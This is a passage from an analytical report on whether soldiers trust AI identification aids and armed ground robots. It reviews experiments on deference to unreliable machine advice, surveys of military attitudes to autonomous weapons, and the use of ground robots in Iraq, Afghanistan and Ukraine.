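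DVIDS describes systems that update a map of friendly positions from time to time, so a squad that has moved since the last update would appear in the wrong place. Another design compares a target's sound, heat and radio emissions with a library and suggests whether the target is friend, foe or neutral. It is the only design DVIDS lists that positively identifies an enemy, and it depends on how well the library covers what is on the battlefield.

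In Dzindolet's ideal case, gunners rely on the aid appropriately and fewer soldiers die by friendly fire. Dzindolet contrasts this with misuse, which is relying on the aid when one shouldn't, and disuse, which is ignoring it when it would help.

One remedy is to tell people how reliable the aid is. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with 24 people who identified simulated targets with and without an aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told only half of the participants what it was. They measured reliance by how much the aid changed a person's readiness to fire. Participants who were told the reliability adjusted their readiness more appropriately than those who had to work it out.

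Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* quotes Hollands, a Canadian defence researcher, on later research into an automatic target detector with a bias, presumably a tendency to err towards one answer. When the researchers told participants about the bias, they followed it more instead of correcting for it. Participants still detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias. Motherboard adds that the detector helped most when soldiers knew how far to trust it, but that claim does not appear in the part of Hollands's email that the article prints.

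*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment in which twelve serving military police fired live rounds at friendly and threatening targets, using a rifle with an identification aid that was right either every time or 60% of the time. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light, and how well they could see had a clear effect (p = .002). With equal numbers of friends and threats, an aid that is right 60% of the time is only a little better than tossing a coin. Soldiers most want an aid's help when they see poorly, which is also when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

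### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook and colleagues studied what happens when people have no way to check a machine's advice. In their first experiment, 135 undergraduates took charge of a simulated armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place, the students saw eight grey aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with either a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol, and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

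Next, a humanoid robot, either physically in the room or projected at about the same size, gave its opinion. It had told the student that it could process such pictures but could make mistakes. It did not actually process them, and it disagreed with the student in half of the trials regardless of who was right. The student then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Students did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct.

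In the other experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 423 adults in the United States did the same task online.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
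| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Because the advice was random, people whose initial answers were right more than half the time were bound to lose accuracy by following it. *Study*, UC Merced's announcement of the results, puts final accuracy at about 50%, but that figure covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Students almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so their final accuracy over all 12 trials would have been about 63%.

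Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are "dramatically disposed to overtrust" unreliable AI, but the participants had some reason to follow the robot. In both experiments, those who changed their answers had been only about 50% confident in them, while those who kept theirs had been about 66% confident. Someone who is guessing can expect to do better by following a partner that is even slightly more accurate than chance, and the researchers had presented the robot as a competent partner. On a scale from 1 to 5, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.78 and their own as 2.85.

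The students also had almost no way to find out that the robot was useless. If it had been as good as they were, and its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs, the two would have disagreed in about 40% of trials (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), or roughly five out of 12. It disagreed in six, which is too close to five for anyone to have detected a fault. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people accept a claim that a machine is competent when nothing contradicts it, but weaker evidence that they keep trusting a machine they can see is failing. A soldier who receives a new UGV and a briefing from its manufacturer may be in a similar position to the students.

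Giving the robot a human shape made little difference. Online participants changed 67.9% of contested answers when the robot was humanoid, 68.9% when it was a box with cameras that talked in the same way, and 65.1% when it was a box that gave its verdict only as text. A tracked robot that shows a label on a screen could presumably be almost as persuasive.

Participants were less willing to abandon a judgment of "civilian" than one of "enemy". A faulty robot was therefore more likely to stop them from firing than to make them fire. This is reassuring for civilian safety, but less so for the safety of a squad that depends on covering fire.

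Holbrook and colleagues suggest reducing deference by making people deliberate before they see the advice, or by giving it only on request. Participants in these experiments had already recorded an answer and a confidence rating before the robot gave its advice. They still changed most of the answers it disagreed with, so recording a first judgement is probably not enough.

### Gunners who ignored the labels

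Australian officer cadets reacted quite differently to unreliable advice. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 cadets played a gunner who protects colleagues on foot with a remote weapon from 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared and produced a weapon or a harmless object. The object was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned them that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

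Some clips had text labels like those AI software produces, and some of these labels were deliberately wrong. Other clips had no labels. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the first 54 cadets made the right decision. The researchers suspected the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets, but the labels again had no statistically significant effect. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

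The cadets were right to stop relying on the labels. As many labels were wrong as correct, so they were no more informative than the random robot's opinions. The cadets ignored bad advice while Holbrook's participants followed it, probably mainly because the cadets could compare each label with what they saw. Holbrook's students and online adults had only a fading memory of a picture shown briefly. But the groups differed in other ways too. The robot commented on people's answers and they then had to decide again, whereas the labels were simply displayed on the screen.

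The results with blurred footage also leave some doubt about whether the labels had no influence. For a man in uniform with a rifle, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. It is odd that cadets would do so much better with a wrong label than with none, and 27 cadets were too few to separate this gap from chance. Cadets also said more often that a correct label had helped them when the footage was blurred (38%, against 29% with clear footage), so reliance on labels may well grow as the picture gets worse.

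The labels also did not stop cadets from shooting men who were holding cameras. When the label was wrong, cadets made the right decision about a man in uniform an estimated 94% of the time if he produced a rifle, but only 32% of the time if he produced the camera. They shot about two in three of the men with cameras, and about four in five when the footage was blurred. The researchers attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels did not measurably improve decisions, so the cadets may have made avoidable errors by ignoring the AI when it was right.

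Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger. They report that cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. These figures can't be correct as described, because half of the clips showed a weapon and the cadets were right in only 77.6% of clips overall. The figures fit much better if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, the cadets fired in about 68% of the clear clips and 72% of the blurred ones, so they fired too readily. Most of them felt confident even when they were wrong.

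The scoring also treated producing a weapon as proof of hostile intent, which a gunner can't assume in an area where civilians carry weapons. The clips therefore tested whether cadets could recognise an object more than whether they could judge what the person holding it was about to do.

### Sending the armoured robot first

A search task from the University of Michigan comes closer to the choice a squad leader makes about a UGV. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) describe a computer game in which a soldier and a drone search a town for gunmen. The drone scans each building and reports the chance that a gunman is inside. A software agent with some extra information about the buildings then recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured robot for protection. The robot takes about 15 seconds to arrive, but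 a player who meets a gunman without it loses five points of health.

Because the drone gives the odds, the players face something closer to known risk than to the ambiguity of the figure in the doorway. Even so, the task shows how hard it is to infer trust from a decision. Sending the robot makes sense if the chance of a gunman, multiplied by the value of five health points, exceeds the value of 15 seconds. A player who would give up a minute to save five points should send it if the chance is above 25%, while one who would give up only 20 seconds should send it only above 75%. At 50% they would make opposite choices, even if both had the same trust in the drone, the agent and the robot.

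Bhat and Shi's model of the player makes a similar allowance. If *t* is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and *q* is the chance that the player would have chosen the recommended action anyway, the chance of following the advice is:

*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*

When trust is 0.6 and *q* is 0.9, the player follows the advice 96% of the time. An observer could easily mistake this for almost complete trust, though the player would usually have done the same without advice.

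The model updates trust with a version of Guo and Yang's running totals, counting advice as a success if the recommended action turned out at least as well for the player as the alternative. Good advice can therefore count as a failure. If there is a 40% chance of a gunman, a cautious player should send the robot, but six times out of ten the building will be empty and the player will have lost 15 seconds. Soldiers who judge a machine only by results could lose trust in it for being sensibly careful. The game's trust slider showed the reported threat level next to the outcome, which may have helped players judge the advice more fairly.

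The researchers ran two experiments with a total of 54 people. Some versions of the agent used their own balance between time and health, while another learned each player's balance and adopted it. When the agent started with a good estimate of what people generally wanted, adopting the player's priorities brought no benefit. When it started without one, adopting them increased players' trust in the agent and their intention to rely on it, but the team performed no better. People can therefore trust a machine more because it adopts their priorities, even if it is no better at finding gunmen.

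### Ignoring the machine or deferring to it

Whether people should ignore a machine or defer to it depends on how often it is right. The Australian labels and Holbrook's robot were both right half of the time, so ignoring them was the correct response. Had they been right 95% of the time, the cadets who gave up on the labels after one mistake would have lost useful help, and Holbrook's participants would have gained by changing their minds. To test calibration properly, researchers would have to give the same people good advice in some conditions and bad advice in others, then see whether they relied more on the good advice.

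How far a soldier should defer to a label also depends on what the soldier would do in response. In the market town, a "combatant" label is right half of the time. A squad that ignored it would miss a fighter half of the time, so the label is a good reason to take cover or send a robot for a closer look. But it is a very poor reason to shoot, because a squad that fired whenever the label appeared would kill as many civilians as combatants.

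People can defer to an adviser even when the facts are clear and they are unsure only about what is right. Tossell and colleagues gave 62 US cadets approximate death tolls and asked them to choose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. After a robot or human adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets moved towards sacrificing more civilians. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again, with 16 returning to their original choice.

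Cadets may have followed whichever advice came last, or they may have taken the later advice as permission to return to what they had believed all along. A group that answered three times without advice would have helped distinguish these explanations. Some cadets advised by the robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but the robot was about as persuasive as the human adviser.

### Soldiers, ground robots and real stakes

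Very little of this evidence comes from soldiers who had to make sense of an unclear situation with a real UGV. The military police fired live rounds, but there were only 12 of them and the aid was on a rifle. The Australian cadets used a mouse, and only four of the 81 had combat experience. Holbrook's participants were students and members of the public, and their task was deliberately unlike any real targeting procedure. The ground robot in the Michigan game was virtual. No participant in the simulations risked killing a civilian or being shot for hesitating.

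The army programme that Mezzacappa and colleagues described in 2025 came closer. In a virtual environment, 26 soldiers used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot while researchers measured the soldiers' performance and how much they relied on the machines. One aim was to learn how trust varies with the level of autonomy. In a three-week exercise with simulated ammunition, 11 members of a platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after training, and again after platoon and company missions. Most other studies lack such repeated measurements, but these were for an aircraft, not a ground vehicle. The paper describes the methods but gives no trust scores.

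When six soldiers took the armed four-legged robot to a firing range, it malfunctioned, and only four managed to align its weapon and finish a round of practice. The planned firing at static targets would have shown whether soldiers trusted the robot to hit what they aimed at, but not whether they trusted it to show them who was there. The exercises against live opponents are more promising because opponents hide, units get mixed up and reports arrive late, which creates ambiguity without a script. The researchers fixed cameras and microphones to operators and commanders during these missions. If they match the recordings to the ratings, they could learn whether a soldier's trust fell because the machine had failed or because nobody could tell what it had found.

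## What soldiers say about armed and autonomous vehicles

Few experiments have tested soldiers with real UGVs, but surveys of soldiers' views on military robots are more common. In these surveys, most soldiers accept robots that watch the enemy, fewer accept robots that can shoot, and fewer still accept robots that select their own targets. It is less clear why soldiers make these distinctions, or whether they would make them with a real vehicle. Several of the surveys asked about robots or military AI in general rather than ground vehicles.

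### From watching to firing

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, by Moshkina and Arkin, reports a 2007 online survey about robots in general. Of the 430 people who completed it, 127 had military experience. Respondents judged whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, or an autonomous robot in each of six roles. Separate questions covered situations in which the soldier or robot might take a life. The table shows the share of people with military experience who agreed or strongly agreed.

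| Task | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 92% | 92% | 85% |
| Average of all six roles | 87% | 79% | 55% |
| Situations that may involve killing | 79% | 70% | 44% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 61% | 32% |

Making the robot autonomous reduced support by only 7 points for reconnaissance, but by 29 points for crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people are less willing to accept robots in roles where they expect force to be used against non-combatants. If so, support is weakest in situations where it is hardest to tell who is a threat.

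Some of the reluctance remained even when a soldier made the decisions. Support for crowd control was 17 points lower when a soldier operated a robot than when a soldier was on the spot.

The 127 respondents with a military background were not typical soldiers. About half were robotics researchers, since Moshkina and Arkin report that 27% of the 234 robotics researchers in the survey, or about 63 people, had a military background. Everyone except a few politicians had also asked to take part. Another 87 people started the survey but did not finish, and 43% of them stopped when the questions about roles began, perhaps because the subject made them uncomfortable. These dropouts probably mattered less, because even if all 37 had rejected autonomous robots in every role, average support among all respondents would have fallen only from 51% to about 47%.

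The six roles did not include carrying supplies, and Saremat's final score for Estonian officers left it out too. These surveys therefore cover watching and shooting more than supply work, which many UGVs do.

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Galliott and Wyatt, reports a larger survey, also about robots in general. In early 2019, more than 800 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all between 18 and 24, rated their willingness to deploy in a team with "potentially lethal robots" at four levels of autonomy. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares in the paper.

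| What the robot does | At least somewhat willing | At least somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing without an operator's control | 94% | 3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions by itself, under human control | 87% | 6% |
| Decides how to use force in predefined areas, without direct oversight | 52% | 32% |
| Sets and completes its own tasks anywhere, without human input | Under half | 47% |

Willingness fell by 35 points between the second level and the third, and the share of cadets who were unsure rose from about 7% to about 17%. Among navy cadets, 42% were unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous weapons, as were 48% of army cadets and 50% of air force cadets. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority" would be unwilling, but the unwilling were a majority only if the unsure are counted with them. About 13% were fully willing even at the highest level, compared with 16%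 at the level below.

The survey can't show what put the cadets off at the third level, because that description was the first to mention the use of force and also removed direct human oversight. Some cadets may have accepted an unsupervised robot that only watched, or an armed one that a person supervised.

### Separating the reasons for distrust

An experiment can address this problem by varying each feature separately. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports such an experiment, conducted in October 2023 with nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the country's future generals and admirals. It covered new military technology with AI, not ground vehicles in particular.

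Each officer read nine scenarios about a war between the United States and an opponent of similar strength. The scenarios varied nine features of the technology at random, including whether it was lethal, how much people supervised it and how often it misidentified targets. After each scenario, the officer rated their trust in working with the technology from 1 ("strongly distrust") to 5 ("strongly trust").

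Lushenko then compared average ratings, for example between all scenarios with a supervised system and all those with an unsupervised one, whatever their other features. Because the features varied at random, supervised and unsupervised systems had about the same stated precision on average, so precision can't explain a difference in trust between them.

Officers trusted the technology more when it was non-lethal, when a person supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it protected civilians and friendly troops, contributed more to the mission and complied with international law. Their trust fell sharply when it carried out strikes autonomously. Weak oversight lowered trust even when officers read that rivals such as China or Russia were adopting the same technology.

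One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems for which no human could be held accountable. At 95% accuracy, half of the "combatant" labels in the market town described earlier were wrong. The scenarios described a war between armies, and officers might have set a higher standard for a war fought among civilians.

The experiment produced more than 800 ratings, so the averages are fairly precise for these officers. But the officers may not be typical of the armed forces. Lushenko calls them a convenience sample, meaning people the researcher could reach.

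It is also uncertain how far the results apply to UGVs. Lushenko presented the ratings in 2024 as trust in AI on the battlefield, but *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) presents the October 2023 experiment as a study of AI in strategic decisions. The article argues that officers probably judge AI similarly at every level of war, but it also cites research in which service members distinguished between AI on the battlefield and in the war room. A platoon leader deciding whether to follow a UGV through a gate has different concerns from a general considering a computer's advice on escalation. The preference for supervision probably carries over to UGVs, though the effect may be larger or smaller.

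### Cadets who accepted more mistakes

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at US universities. Nearly 500 completed it. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

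This finding can be consistent with the Australian survey, in which over 86% of cadets called the accuracy of targeting an important concern. A person can value accuracy and still accept less of it for a better chance of success. The Australian cadets could call everything important because they did not have to trade one concern against another, whereas the American cadets had to rate a system that was inaccurate but might help to win. The American results are therefore a better guide to what cadets might tolerate, though the system was imaginary and the ratings had no consequences for the cadets.

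Lushenko presents the gap between cadets and officers as partly generational, which is plausible, but the groups also differed in rank, education and command experience. A colonel who has investigated a mistaken strike may worry more about misidentification than a student, regardless of age. If so, today's cadets could become more cautious as they gain responsibility. Surveying the same cadets again in ten years would help separate the effects of age and career from those of generation.

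Higher trust among people who grew up with computers does not necessarily reflect better judgement. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast discussion with Lushenko and Henschke, the philosopher Sparrow offers two possible explanations for it. People who live with a technology may learn that the old fears were silly, or they may become too used to it to notice that the fears were right. Henschke adds that researchers need to find out whether the technology deserves the trust that either generation gives it. Lushenko's surveys could not do this because the systems did not exist, so there was no performance record to compare with the trust ratings.

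### Estonian soldiers on ground vehicles

Pekarev (2024), in *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*, draws on interviews about UGVs that an Estonian Military Academy research group held with 18 people between July and September 2021. The interviewees were 14 officers (second lieutenant to lieutenant general), two non-commissioned officers and two civilian employees. Eight had some familiarity with operating a UGV, from operator training or service in a unit that used them.

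Interviewees with hands-on experience were more optimistic about the vehicles' potential, while others doubted that the vehicles were ready for military use. Senior officers were particularly sceptical. Some interviewees expected autonomous systems to need more people than conventional forces. They generally preferred to spend money on conventional equipment.

Interviewees' doubts were greatest about identifying targets. They pointed out that fighters may blend in with civilians or paint their faces, which can defeat facial recognition. Nearly all doubted that AI could make such distinctions. Some argued, however, that a machine does not get tired or stressed and might spot things a soldier would miss.

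Because nearly everyone was sceptical, most of the eight people who knew UGVs must have been too. Their experience was associated with optimism about the vehicles, but apparently not with confidence that software could identify fighters. This makes sense, because driving a UGV around a training area shows people how it handles mud and gaps in radio coverage, but not how well its software would recognise a fighter out of uniform.

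The interviews can't show that experience caused the optimism. Soldiers who like machines may be more likely to become operators, and the researchers chose whom to interview. The researchers also left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined and encouraged interviewees to treat them as synonyms. An interviewee who rejected "autonomy" could have been thinking of a supply vehicle that follows a route by itself or of a weapon that chooses its own targets.

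### Who should help when troops are under fire

Soldiers' stated preferences can be hard to interpret, as a dispute about aircraft shows. Between 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 US ground controllers and observers, who help direct air strikes in support of troops. The survey covered conventional aircraft with a pilot aboard and armed drones, such as the Reaper, with a crew elsewhere. People controlled both, so the drones' closest equivalent on the ground is a teleoperated UGV, not an autonomous one.

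When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% of respondents preferred an aircraft with a pilot aboard. When both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk, 63% did. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one A-10, a piloted attack aircraft built to support ground troops, than ten remotely piloted aircraft. Some respondents wanted pilots who shared the danger and so had "skin in the game".

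Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete the mission, from trust, the willingness to use it. Their "trust" is closer to intention to use, as defined earlier. They looked for the level of confidence at which trust develops but could not find one.

Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat were not significantly more likely to prefer them, and neither were those who had worked with drones more than average (p = .308). Support for drones was about twice as high among controllers who had more contact with drone crews, but this difference was not significant either (p = .115). These results are compatible with experience having no effect or a meaningful one. The average controller had worked with drones only 20% of the time, so even the "experienced" group may have included people with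 fairly little experience.

Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, attribute controllers' distrust of drones to unfamiliarity. Howard is a former controller, and he and Askonas argue that few controllers outside special operations had worked with drones often, and that those who had came to trust the crews. They compare the question about A-10s to asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between one horse and ten horseless carriages. They also cite only one documented case of a drone hitting US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens for conventional aircraft, though they acknowledge that there were more conventional aircraft. A rate per strike in support of nearby troops would be a more informative comparison.

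The American think tank CNAS (2018) stresses that a drone pilot has a narrow view of the ground, while a pilot in the cockpit can look around. If this explains the preference for crewed aircraft, drones with a wider view would reduce it, though less among controllers who want a pilot to share their danger.

Drone operators raised a different objection, that controllers' actions contradicted their answers. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) reports that over 70% of Reaper strikes in the battle for Sirte, Libya, were so close to friendly troops that the ground commander had to accept the risk, and some were within 25 metres. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 missiles, about 40% of all coalition strikes there. Strikes by drones and by conventional fighter jets increased together, which the operators take as evidence that controllers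 did not use drones only because nothing better was available.

Those strikes are strong evidence of reliance on drones, because people would have died if the drones had missed, but they are weaker evidence of a preference for them. Anderson and colleagues explain that a Reaper's small missile suits city fighting, where a fighter's bomb could kill friendly troops or trapped civilians. A controller could wish for a pilot overhead and still choose the Reaper because it had the right weapon. The strike records would be better evidence of preference if they also showed which aircraft were available each time and which ones the controller turned down.

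The operators were defending their own profession, but their criticism of the sample is convincing. The survey included fires observers, who are not qualified to direct an aircraft's attack, and it used snowball sampling, in which one respondent leads to the next. Friends may share opinions, so the 450 answers give less information than 450 independent ones would. The survey was also three years old when the operators wrote, and drone crews had gained much experience since.

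### From an answer to an action

The dispute over drones suggests that controllers could say they prefer one machine while relying heavily on another. Soldiers' stated preferences about UGVs may similarly differ from what they rely on, and several weaknesses in the surveys make it hard to predict behaviour from them.

| Study | Respondents | Machine in question | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
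| Moshkina and Arkin | 127 people with military experience | Robots in general | Most asked to take part |
| Galliott and Wyatt | More than 800 Australian cadets | Robots in general | At one academy |
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 officers and nearly 500 cadets | Military AI in general | Convenience sample of officers, cadets in officer training |
| Pekarev | 18 Estonian military personnel | UGVs | Researchers selected them |
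| Macdonald and Schneider | About 450 controllers and observers | Aircraft | Through other respondents |

Only Pekarev's interviews were about ground vehicles, and they had the fewest participants. Members of the two largest cadet groups had not yet commanded soldiers in combat. None of the surveys showed respondents a real machine, so an officer could rate an imaginary weapon four out of five without any risk that it would kill the wrong person.

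Soldiers also have less choice than the questions imply. A cadet who is "unwilling to deploy" alongside a robot will probably have to go if ordered, but a young officer can often decide how much the unit uses the robot once it is there. Galliott and Wyatt expect that soldiers whose lieutenant distrusts a machine will ignore it, use it as little as possible or leave it behind. Some of the West Point platoons did this with the dog-like robot.

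A survey's wording can also prompt objections that respondents might not have to a machine they know. In the Australian survey, 27 cadets were at least somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot that did nothing without an operator. Yet Australian forces already use armoured vehicles with remotely operated gun turrets, and Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve with them. The word "robot" may have made the cadets think of robots in films.

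In the podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support systems they don't trust, because military leaders describe AI as essential for staying ahead of an enemy. An army could therefore buy an armed UGV with the approval of officers who would rather not depend on it. Lushenko's 2026 article adds that the wish to give an acceptable answer is probably strong in the military, where leaders set the culture.

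Newer research has not filled the gap. The 2026 article uses answers from 2023, so it may not reflect what officers think now. It also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers judged AI by largely similar criteria. Defense One (2026) reports a study of AI decision aids in which West Point cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI as a comparison group. Knowledge of AI could make cadets more confident or more alert to mistakes, so knowledge scores cannot replace measures of either.

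In Szikora's (2025) Hungarian survey, *Who can support the introduction of self-driving military vehicles?*, trust in the cybersecurity of self-driving cars was strongly correlated with fear of new technology, concern about privacy and fear of failure. People may worry about hacking as well as driving. But the survey covered attitudes to civilian and military uses together, so it doesn't measure how far soldiers trust an armed vehicle.

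### Moral objection and doubt about performance

A soldier may refuse to work with an armed autonomous vehicle because of doubts about its performance, such as whether it might mistake a farmer for a fighter. Another may refuse on moral grounds, believing that no machine should decide to kill, even one that never makes a mistake. On most questionnaires, both would simply report low trust or unwillingness to work with the vehicle.

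Familiarity may affect soldiers who doubt a vehicle's accuracy differently from those who object to it on moral grounds. Suppose 60 out of 100 soldiers would refuse to deploy with a vehicle that chooses its own targets, 25 only because they doubt its accuracy, 15 only on moral grounds and 20 for both reasons. If training with an extremely accurate vehicle removed all the doubts but left the moral objections, 35 would still refuse.

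| Reason for refusing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Only doubt about performance | 25 | 0 |
| Only moral objection | 15 | 15 |
| Both | 20 | 20, now only on moral grounds |
| Total | 60 | 35 |

The training would have changed what 45 soldiers believed about the vehicle but reduced the number refusing to deploy with it by only 25, from 60 to 35. Another course would not remove the remaining refusals, because those soldiers no longer have any doubts for it to address. Macdonald and Schneider's search for the point at which confidence creates trust would also fail with these soldiers, since no level of confidence would make them trust the vehicle.

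Several of the surveys give some evidence of moral objections. Moshkina and Arkin asked about autonomous robots in different roles and specified that the robots would follow the same rules of engagement as human soldiers, but respondents still accepted them much less often. Lushenko's experiment varied stated precision separately, and autonomous strikes still lowered trust. Neither result is conclusive, because respondents may not have believed what they read. An officer can accept that a weapon is accurate in tests and still expect it to fail when an enemy jams its sensors.

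Doubts about performance were common. Among the Australian cadets, 83% rated safety as an important risk and over 86% said the same of accuracy, compared with 75.5% for loss of human control and 59.4% for accountability. Many of the Estonian interviewees talked about practical matters, and military ethics was not a central concern. But Pekarev reports a recurring belief that people must make life-and-death decisions. The interviewees may have taken this for granted and seen no need to argue for it, and Pekarev suggests that the questions may not have prompted deeper thought about ethics.

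Some objections that sound moral depend on performance. An officer who distrusts a weapon because it would kill too many civilians should trust it more if it killed fewer. The officer who asked for 95% accuracy from weapons with no accountable human seems to have been willing to accept better performance in place of accountability.

Accountability can also change without any improvement in the machine. Pekarev's interviewees generally held the commander who gives the order responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. A clear rule assigning responsibility this way might satisfy a soldier who worries that nobody would answer for a wrongful death, but it would not satisfy one who thinks that killing requires a human decision each time.

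Familiarity with a UGV may not remove every doubt about its performance. A platoon soon learns how often the vehicle gets stuck, but it may never find out whether a man the vehicle identified as a fighter was one. Doubts about driving should therefore fade sooner than doubts about identification, provided the vehicle drives well.

Moral objections may also fade over years of use, as Sparrow worries that people stop noticing what is wrong with a technology. According to Lushenko, his research with Sparrow suggests that cadets can learn to trust and support "minotaur warfare", in which an AI directs human soldiers, about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions. But none of these surveys measured the same soldiers' moral views before and after they worked with an armed machine.

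Researchers could start by asking soldiers, before and after training, how often they expect the vehicle to identify people correctly and whether they would let it fire by itself if it made no more mistakes than a trained soldier. If training changed only the first answer, an army would have reason to let the vehicle search for targets but leave the decision to fire with a person.

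## Ground robots in war: what soldiers hand over and what they keep

Soldiers who use a UGV in war often stake lives on it, which survey respondents and people in simulators never do. The soldiers' choices are strong evidence that they rely on the UGV but weaker evidence that they trust it, since they may use it only because every alternative is worse.

### Bomb disposal in Iraq and Afghanistan

Bomb-disposal specialists had to make such choices long before robots carried supplies in Ukraine. *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013) cites estimates that homemade bombs caused over 70% of American combat casualties in Iraq in 2007 and half of those in Afghanistan. Insurgents often watched the specialists work so they could set off a bomb when it would do the most harm, or used a bomb to lure the specialists within range of a sniper.

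Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they used every day. News stories had described specialists becoming attached to their robots, and Carpenter thought that attachment might affect their decisions. For example, a specialist who is fond of a robot might hesitate to send it towards a bomb, and someone who saw only the hesitation could mistake it for distrust.

The interviews suggested that specialists did not expect the same things from a robot as from a teammate, but some still attributed human traits to robots. Carpenter calls this mixed relationship the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". The study had 23 participants, some of whom Carpenter sought through social media, so it can show that such relationships exist but not how common they are or how often they change a decision.

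Yagoda's account of Timothy Johns, the US Navy specialist who searched a house in Baquba without a robot, shows how hard such decisions are to interpret. The area had bombs at almost every intersection, and Johns had just dealt with three. Under the stairwell of the house he found two pipe bombs joined by detonating cord, which then went off.

If Johns was right that the robot was unreliable indoors, his trust in it was well calibrated, and his mistake was to think the house safer than it was. He might have tried even an unreliable robot if he had expected a bomb to go off. Undertrust alone therefore doesn't explain the decision, although an observer might easily have recorded it as undertrust.

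Some of the reluctance to use robots in those years came from how the military introduced them, more than from individual soldiers. Yagoda cites a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, on how the military rushed unmanned systems into use while they were still in development. Training lagged, and units never fully adopted many of the systems.

### When the alternative is worse

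Soldiers can also start to rely on a robot without trusting it more. Suppose a commander expects a supply robot to get through 60% of the time and soldiers on foot to get through 95%. On a quiet front, where a soldier dies on one trip in 1,000, the commander sends soldiers. Then enemy drones arrive and the risk rises to one death in ten trips, so the commander sends the robot every time. The commander now relies on the robot completely but still expects it to fail four times in ten.

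Something similar happened in Ukraine. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* attributes the growing use of UGVs to "kill zones" 5 to 30 miles deep, where both sides destroy vehicles of any kind. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) mentions soldiers who had to walk up to 25 km to reach or leave their positions.

Bidochko also describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His rescuers lost six ground robots trying to reach him. The seventh completed a 64 km mission and brought him back alive.

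The rescuers need not have trusted the robots much to keep sending them. Under Guo and Yang's rule for updating trust, with the weights from the earlier supply-vehicle example, six failures in a row would reduce trust from 0.80 to 0.20. Sending a seventh robot would still make sense. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) prices one armed Ukrainian model at $10,000 to $30,000. If the six lost robots cost about as much, the rescuers gave up at most $180,000 of equipment to save a man's life.

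The same reasoning may apply to Russian units. Ukraine says its forces hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that the losses forced Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). If so, Russian units went back to people because they ran short of robots, not because they stopped trusting them. But this is one side's account of its enemy, and the Ukrainian General Staff counts only 3,213 Russian robots since 2022.

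### Supplies, casualties and mines

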